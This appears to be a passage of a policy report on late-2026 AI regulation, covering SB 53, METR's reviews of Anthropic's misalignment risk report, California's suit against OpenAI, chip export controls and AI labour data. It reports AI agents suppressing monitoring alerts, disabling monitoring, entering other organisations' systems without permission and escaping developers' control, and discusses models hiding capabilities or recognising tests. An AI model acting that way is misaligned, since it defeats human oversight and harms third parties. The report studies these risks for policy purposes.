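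In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei cited, among other things, Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its decision to delay releasing Mythos. These are evidence that the company will sometimes give something up for safety, but they don't strengthen the compliance framework.

The separate framework is also a predictable response to SB 53. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, so the company's lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible there and put more ambitious goals elsewhere. Even a conscientious company might do this so that it can change its methods without risking a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a few specific commitments, for example on when a company must test a model before its own staff use it, and letting the company choose the test.

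Whistleblowers could reveal what a vague framework leaves out, but the act gives special protection only to staff who work on the relevant risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The general whistleblower law that covers everyone else mainly protects reports of suspected violations, so it offers little protection to an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

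Employees left out of the protection may well be the first to notice a problem. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An engineer who maintained the affected servers might see this before anyone on a safety team. Extending the protection to all employees would place little burden on companies unless they wanted to punish someone for speaking up.

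Filings may also become routine paperwork. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to write a memo on whether the law covers them, assign staff to each duty and track each filing separately. A company could follow all of this sensible advice without learning anything new about its models. But if companies answered the same questions every quarter, officials could spot sudden changes or compare developers. This would require a standard format and state staff who ask about surprising answers. New York is better placed to do this than California because its new office can write rules and has already opened an online portal. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

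### What METR saw that the public did not

Some of the most informative disclosures of 2026 were voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, goes much further than the summaries that SB 53 requires. In a long section on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act on aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic divides its case into eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models probably can't hide strong capabilities from testers, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

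This structure lets an outsider who accepts seven of the claims explain why the eighth fails and what difference that makes. An SB 53 summary that gave only the company's conclusion would leave much less to examine.

In October, METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, using an internal version that contained material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

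They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is arguably more worrying than their view of the July models. If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic might not notice when it no longer holds.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have been too confident in that monitoring. SB 53 also allows redactions, and the act gives officials no general right to see what a company has removed, so a statutory filing could mislead readers in the same way without anyone in the state government knowing.

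METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts and METR did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto can be a problem, because the public never learns of reviews that a company has blocked.

Secrecy remained a problem even when reviewers had more access. In November, after seeing extensive internal data, METR published a second review, this time of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also published a related study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*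 (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered, but readers still had to take its word for much of the argument.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot do this job because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

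California's law applies to every large frontier developer, including those that would never invite METR to review them, but the state learns little about how a company reached its conclusions. Even Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. No American state requires the kind of review METR did, which assessed whether the company's reasoning about risk was any good.

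### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit's two claims rest on older, more general law rather than on SB 53, even though the attorney general is the only one who can seek SB 53's penalties. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), one claim comes under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance.

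In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users more than its benefits to society can justify. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, and had done so without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws.

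SB 53 could still be relevant to the case indirectly, because a practice that violates another statute can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. But the main news accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53, and the reported allegations do not depend on it.

There are good legal reasons to look beyond SB 53, which requires a company to publish its plans, follow them and report certain events, but doesn't require safe testing. The attack apparently killed or injured no one, so it would have been a critical safety incident only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length over whether either condition was met. The state would also have to show that the models involved were above the compute threshold, which McCandlish implies they were not.

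The remedies also differ. California wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The fines under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order is likely to matter far more than either fine.

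Bonta's investigation also seems to have produced information that SB 53 had not made public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's own reports, not from confirmed attacks, and most of the incidents would probably not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An attorney general can use a subpoena to compel a company to answer questions, as Bonta did in October, whereas the Office of Emergency Services mostly has to wait for companies to decide that they have something to report.

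Bonta had another source of leverage, because OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Few states will have such an agreement with a frontier developer.

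OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. No court has ruled on the allegations. If California wins, it will have shown that a state can act against dangerous AI development without an AI-specific law, at least after an attack. General law is less useful for preventing a first attack, since prosecutors usually need a harm, a threatened harm or a false statement before they can go to court.

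More than ten months after California's transparency law took effect, Bonta wrote in the complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations and of the future risk was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Two days later, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

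## Chip export controls as a way to buy time

Although California can take OpenAI to court, no American government can demand a risk assessment from a developer in Beijing. But the United States can limit the chips that developer uses. Supporters of chip export controls say they slow Chinese AI companies down, giving American companies and officials more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

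### How the controls work

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. The Institute for Progress argues that, of the three, government policy can shape only access to computing power for long. Ideas spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and anyone can copy a file, but chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after AI chips. Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture chips for other companies, using machines from a handful of firms, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. If a few governments agree, they can cut a country off from most of the world's chip supply.

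American export law also applies to foreign factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, a company abroad that makes an advanced chip with American technology may need the same permission as an American exporter.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. If a chip is over the limit for a destination, the seller has to apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse.

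A developer with fewer chips must train for longer or train a smaller model. A run of 10^26 operations that takes four months on 10,000 chips would take more than three years on 1,000, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. To finish in four months, the developer would be limited to 10^25 operations.

Chip shortages also make it harder to run models that are already trained. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and within days was apologising for how slowly it ran. In *Ban the H20*, published the same year, Venkat Somala, a former congressional committee staffer, argues that this affects research as well as customers. He explains that newer models do more computation when they answer a question, and developers use the answers to train the next model,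 so a company that can't run its models at scale also improves them more slowly.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. Controls on finished chips take effect as soon as China's existing stocks become inadequate. Controls on chipmaking machines work over years, by limiting how many chips China can make.

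BIS revised the rules on 17 October 2023. The 2022 version restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing that connection. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced this test with performance density, roughly a chip's processing performance divided by its area. BIS also required sellers to notify it about some chips just under the limits, extended licensing to 43 countries to catch resale through third parties, and covered more chipmaking machines, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese rules. BIS expanded the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which added more machines and many more Chinese companies.

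The Biden administration went much further in its last week in office. It issued a rule that would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Eighteen allies would have been largely exempt, many other countries would have had a national cap, and licences for the most sensitive destinations would probably have been refused. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

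US policy on selling chips to China changed several times. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier limits. The administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Early in 2026 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, and in November that it was no longer shipping the chip to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

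Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found that they could rent computing power instead of owning the chips. In 2023, BIS had barred anyone from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

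BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Even at full speed, a cluster of that size would need over four years for a training run of 10^26 operations, though only about five months for 10^25. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one. A Chinese company could probably still rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected data centres, which would help it much more with serving customers than with training a large model.

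The rule covers chips already in place, and an operator with a Chinese customer above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company, in which case the supplier must send BIS monthly reports.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access. Congress has not passed one. BIS now says that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

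### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was still considering three bills that would strengthen the controls.

The MATCH Act would require the administration to persuade allied governments to close the main gaps in their controls on chipmaking machines, or else act alone. The Institute for Progress thinks the most important gap is in controls on deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon and which some Chinese factories can still buy. The bill would also restrict maintenance of machines already in China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

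The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law and give Congress at least 30 days' notice of certain licences. Congress could block a licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution, but the president can veto one, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

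The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that one has reached a prohibited user.

For supporters of new chip limits, the annual defence bill offers the best chance of quick passage. The House version contained no comparable chip provisions, but as of 23 November a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The push for limits had gained momentum after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push* says that US officials had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected smuggling. On 1 December Huang told Congress that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone it expected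 to divert them, but he accepted that some had ended up in China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already called new limits highly probable.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put China several months behind the US in AI. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing body, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

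Test scores can make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. That could still be consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores may take months to close.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the best evidence for those who think the controls have failed. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that users of Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences, put it first for building web pages and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text. Moonshot charged much less than its American rivals. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models on hacking tasks, the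 area that worried governments most.

By late November the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. It cites a September estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, and suggests that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. But a recent change to the index's methods had slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, which accounts for part of the difference.

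None of these figures shows how much of the lead is due to export controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. American companies also have more money, which may explain part of the lead. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor, which is plausible, but his essay gives no estimate of how large the lead would have been without them.

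The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that this gives it the eight-month lead. But the lead depends on more than computing power. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a country with a tenth of the computing power should be about 20 months behind. China's lag is less than half that, presumably because its developers use their chips efficiently, concentrate them on a few models and learn from American ones. The institute itself expects diminishing returns and says that raising the advantage from ten times to well over a hundred would add only "several months" to the lead.

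### Leaks, and what happened when one closed

The same institute estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. If both ratios are roughly right, China makes only about 10 to 20% of the computing power its companies use. The rest comes from foreign chips, which the institute says Chinese companies access through licensed sales, smuggling, foundries that unknowingly or carelessly produce chips for Chinese front companies, and rented data centres abroad.

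Smuggling is the hardest to measure. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in roughly the three months after April 2025. Rented computing power may have mattered more for the best models. The White House says that Moonshot used a cloud service in Thailand to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips, which China cannot legally buy.

Chinese developers have also reduced the amount of computing they need. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The White House accused Moonshot of using a Claude model to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot says K3's improvement came from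 its own changes to the model's design. An American industry estimate suggests that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead, at least as much as all the chip controls proposed so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in this claim, since distilled models compete with theirs at lower prices.

The November rule is the closest thing to a test of the controls' effects. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the interval to grow to a year or more, which could delay K4 until about the middle of 2027.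 Capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November 2026, could slip into 2027 for similar reasons, though better defences against distillation had already delayed it.

An extra six months is a large effect for one rule, but it is a forecast and depends on Moonshot being cut off completely. The company has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Operators may also get licences, which BIS will consider case by case. Companies also differ in how exposed they are. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips.

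### A lead has to be spent

Suppose that in January an American company finishes a model that could do serious damage, and needs five months to make it safe. Chip controls would delay a Chinese company's similar model from April to September.

| What the American company does | Chinese model three months behind | Chinese model eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | No safety work, three months ahead | No safety work, eight months ahead |
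| Waits five months | Five months of safety work, two months behind | Five months of safety work, three months ahead |

With chip controls, the company loses less by waiting, because it can finish its safety work and still be first. But if it releases the model in January anyway, before that work is done, the controls have increased its lead without making the model safer.

The company also has competitors at home. If another American developer is one month behind, waiting five months means falling behind that developer, however far behind China is. This is a realistic problem, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model on the index that Tom's Hardware cites. An eight-month lead over China gives American companies eight months to be careful only if they all slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

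Even if nobody develops AI more slowly, a lead gives defenders time to prepare while only American companies have a dangerous capability. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to be able to run a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year, which left about four months to find and repair vulnerable software. But this works only if the developer keeps the model away from attackers in the meantime. If a company published the weights on the first day, defenders would have no time, whatever chips China had. Somebody must still hold back a release, as the US government did when it applied export controls to AI models in June 2026.

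Supporters of the controls say they want to use the time. The institute suggests that American companies could move computing power from automated AI research to safety and security work. In a later essay, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass all three chip bills but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian countries might reach powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the essay at length, thinks the lead leaves more room for caution than Amodei believes.

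Staying ahead of China conflicts somewhat with using the lead to be more cautious, because a company that uses six months of its lead for testing shortens that lead by six months. None of the chip rules or the three bills requires American developers to use any of their lead this way. Unless another policy does, the safety benefit depends on what a few competing companies choose to do.

### Bargaining power and knowledge of where chips are

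Controls could also help the United States negotiate, because it could offer to relax them if China accepted limits on dangerous AI development. China's continued use of foreign chips suggests that it would value such an offer, although Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it would not accept every chip.

So far, the United States has mostly traded export controls for things other than a safety agreement. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they own at least half. In November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the extension for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Under the H200 licences, the Treasury was promised a share of Nvidia's revenue. Each deal uses up bargaining power that the government might later need for an agreement on safety, and shows Beijing that American security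 rules are negotiable.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is partly an attempt to stop this. It would make it harder for a president to give up the controls, whether for little in return or for something worthwhile. A version that let Congress approve an exchange for a verified safety agreement would keep more of the bargaining power.

Export rules can also help the government learn where the chips are. The Institute for Progress wants chipmakers to know their customers and BIS to keep a registry of AI chips, and the monthly reports under the November rule are a small step towards one. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking technology. A registry would help investigators trace smuggled chips and help governments verify an agreement to slow down.

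Of the benefits claimed for the controls, the information from a chip registry is most like what transparency laws produce. It would have some value whether AI progress turned out fast or slow. But a registry would leave out chips that smugglers have already moved and every chip that Huawei makes. As Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, American officials will know less about how much computing power those developers have.

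### Lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency

Huang has long argued that the controls hurt the United States. In 2025 he complained that they had effectively closed a $50 billion Chinese market to American industry. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo puts the cost to chip and equipment companies worldwide at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he does not show how he arrived at the figure. He expects the losses to reduce their research budgets for years. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it can't sell to China, so its own loss is probably well below $50 billion a year. Nvidia also can't blame American rules for H200 sales it lost because of Beijing's restrictions.

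Huang's stronger argument is that Chinese companies will come to depend on Nvidia's chips if they can buy them, whereas a ban gives Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected market in which to grow and improve. Nvidia profits if policymakers agree with him. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway, and that selling it chips would only help it during the many years this will take.

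China's restrictions on buying the H200 support Amodei on one point, because they show that the government is already trying to avoid dependence on foreign chips. But not all Chinese companies shared that aim. Moonshot was still renting Nvidia chips abroad in 2026 and turned to domestic suppliers only when it expected to lose access to Nvidia's. The controls therefore probably do bring Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, and engineers who have to make its chips work. DeepSeek is already converting its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's.

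It is uncertain how quickly this will help China. Its chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing power for training, and Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but he expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

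If Chan is right, the controls buy time now but reduce bargaining power later. That is a good trade if the most dangerous period for AI comes within the next two or three years, but a poor one if it comes in the late 2030s, when China may no longer need foreign chips. Controls on chipmaking machines could make the trade better, since Huawei can't fully exploit a protected market if it can't make enough chips. This is why supporters consider the MATCH Act so important.

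Until November 2026, American officials had the option of cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips, although they could not take back chips those companies owned. They have now used that power under the new rule, and it will be less effective next time because Chinese developers have strong reason not to depend on rented American chips again.

The chip shortage also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Mint explains that a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let others run its model. American hosting services can then supply the computing power the company could not buy. If the controls have led to more open releases, they have weakened governments' ability to contain a dangerous model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

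### Retaliation and cooperation

China responded to earlier controls with its own, and by May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers use in products such as electric cars and electronics. Triolo expected production stoppages in the short term and large costs later, as Western countries built new supply chains. Trade disputes were going on at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this was a response to chip controls.

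The most serious safety objection is that the controls may prevent the cooperation they are supposed to make possible. Triolo argues that no international safety regime can work without China, and that China will not join one while the United States is trying to hold back its AI industry. He also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building decisive AI with Taiwanese-made chips, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. He does not estimate how likely this is, and Beijing has other reasons for its policy on Taiwan, but even a small increase in the risk of war over the island would be a serious harm.

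Triolo points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei now answers that the chip-sharing coalition of democracies he proposes should gradually make joining more attractive than staying out. The Institute for Progress similarly thinks a larger lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations.

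The evidence so far doesn't settle whether chip export controls help or hinder cooperation with China on AI safety. China presented its own network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, and in August 2026 the institute recommended using an existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare joint guidelines. So the controls have not ended all contact. But the pressure they create has not produced an agreement on AI safety, and American negotiators have yet to offer to relax them in exchange for one.

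## Collecting data on AI's effects on jobs

Unlike chip export controls, labour data collection doesn't restrict sales or give other governments a reason to retaliate. The main difficulty is finding data that would help a government decide what to do.

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers buys an AI system that reads claims and drafts replies. It could lay off 20 people, or stop hiring trainees and let the department shrink to 80 as people leave. It could also pay new recruits less, or keep everyone and handle more claims. The first three would each call for a different policy, and the last might not call for any. To tell these responses apart, officials need to know which employers use AI, which tasks they give it, and what then happens to hiring, pay and layoffs.

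The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) explains that AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive and so increase demand for their labour. The paper concludes that studies can't yet determine the net effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

### Surveys, payrolls and usage data

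Every month, US officials interview a sample of households for the Current Population Survey (CPS). It covers people in and out of work and records their age and occupation. But even a large national sample contains few 23-year-olds who work in accounting, for example. And someone who didn't get a job usually doesn't know whether AI was the reason.

Employers know more about how they use AI. Genre and Parpais, writing for France's central bank, describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These expectations may be wrong, so it would help to compare firms' answers with what they later do. Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, asked a Senate subcommittee in July 2026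 for business surveys to be linked to data on actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

Payroll records are available sooner than most survey data and are more detailed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known American study of AI and jobs, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The researchers can follow millions of workers each month by age and occupation. However, their sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. ADP, a private company, also decides whether researchers get the data, and it hides employers' identities, so researchers can't check which firms use AI.

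State governments already hold wage records for most workers, because employers report wages for unemployment insurance. These records generally don't include a worker's occupation. Palagashvili wants employers to add it. Officials could then see which jobs were growing or shrinking without relying on a sample or on one company's clients.

AI companies can see how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index estimates what share of conversations with Claude relates to each kind of work task. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps someone do it. Asking for a finished report would probably fall in the first group, and asking for comments on a draft in the second. Claude does the sorting, and the data covers only Anthropic's customers. The index also can't show what happens to anyone's job, since an insurer might ask Claude the same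 questions whether it was cutting staff or taking on more work.

The Workforce Transparency Act, a bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in 2026, would have the Labor Department gather such data from many companies and publish it. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters, along with Erik Brynjolfsson, the lead author of the ADP study. Companies could choose whether to take part, which makes their support less surprising. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* explains that officials couldn't treat a refusal as evidence against a company, though they could go to court over data it had knowingly misrepresented. A company could therefore decline to take part if its figures suggested that it was helping customers cut jobs.

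### Layoff notices and the bills in Congress

Large American employers generally have to warn the government before a mass layoff. In 2025 New York began asking on its form whether AI was a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts nationwide, counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts it recorded in that period.

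Neither number is reliable. Executives may prefer to tell investors that they are replacing staff with AI rather than admit that sales are poor, and DG Trésor warns that AI is sometimes a pretext for layoffs with other causes. But they have little to gain from blaming AI on a government form, and may expect bad publicity if they do. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance the form's checkbox would be only a formality.

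Even an honest employer may not know how to answer. If the insurer buys its AI system, loses customers and then lays off 20 people, it could reasonably attribute the layoffs to either one. If it stops hiring trainees, it doesn't have to file a notice.

Other states are trying to count AI-related layoffs anyway. Connecticut's rule on reporting them took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September, will require notice from July 2027 when AI causes a mass layoff. A state agency will have to publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring. The hiring study could be more useful than the totals, since it can cover jobs that employers never filled.

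In Congress, Warner and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in late 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and other workforce effects every quarter, according to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is impacting jobs*. The Labor Department would then publish the results. Three House members introduced a version in the summer of 2026, but the measure had not become law by early December. If it did, regular reports from many employers would be harder to ignore than scattered state forms, but companies would still have to decide which layoffs to attribute to AI.

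The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, relies less on companies' explanations. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts and have officials track how workers move between affected jobs. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

Some of this may not need a new law. In a letter to the statistical agencies, nine senators from both parties asked for an AI supplement to the CPS and for more detail in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which employers report how many people they hire and lose. According to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*, the senators want that survey to record the occupations and wages of people who join and leave. This would help show whether employers are hiring fewer people for particular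 jobs, which layoff notices don't record. The Labor Department was also close to launching an AI workforce hub in May 2026, as FedScoop reported.

### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

To look for AI's effects on jobs, researchers usually first score each occupation's exposure to AI, which is roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. They then check whether employment has changed more in highly exposed occupations.

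Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted American occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed firms that were in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

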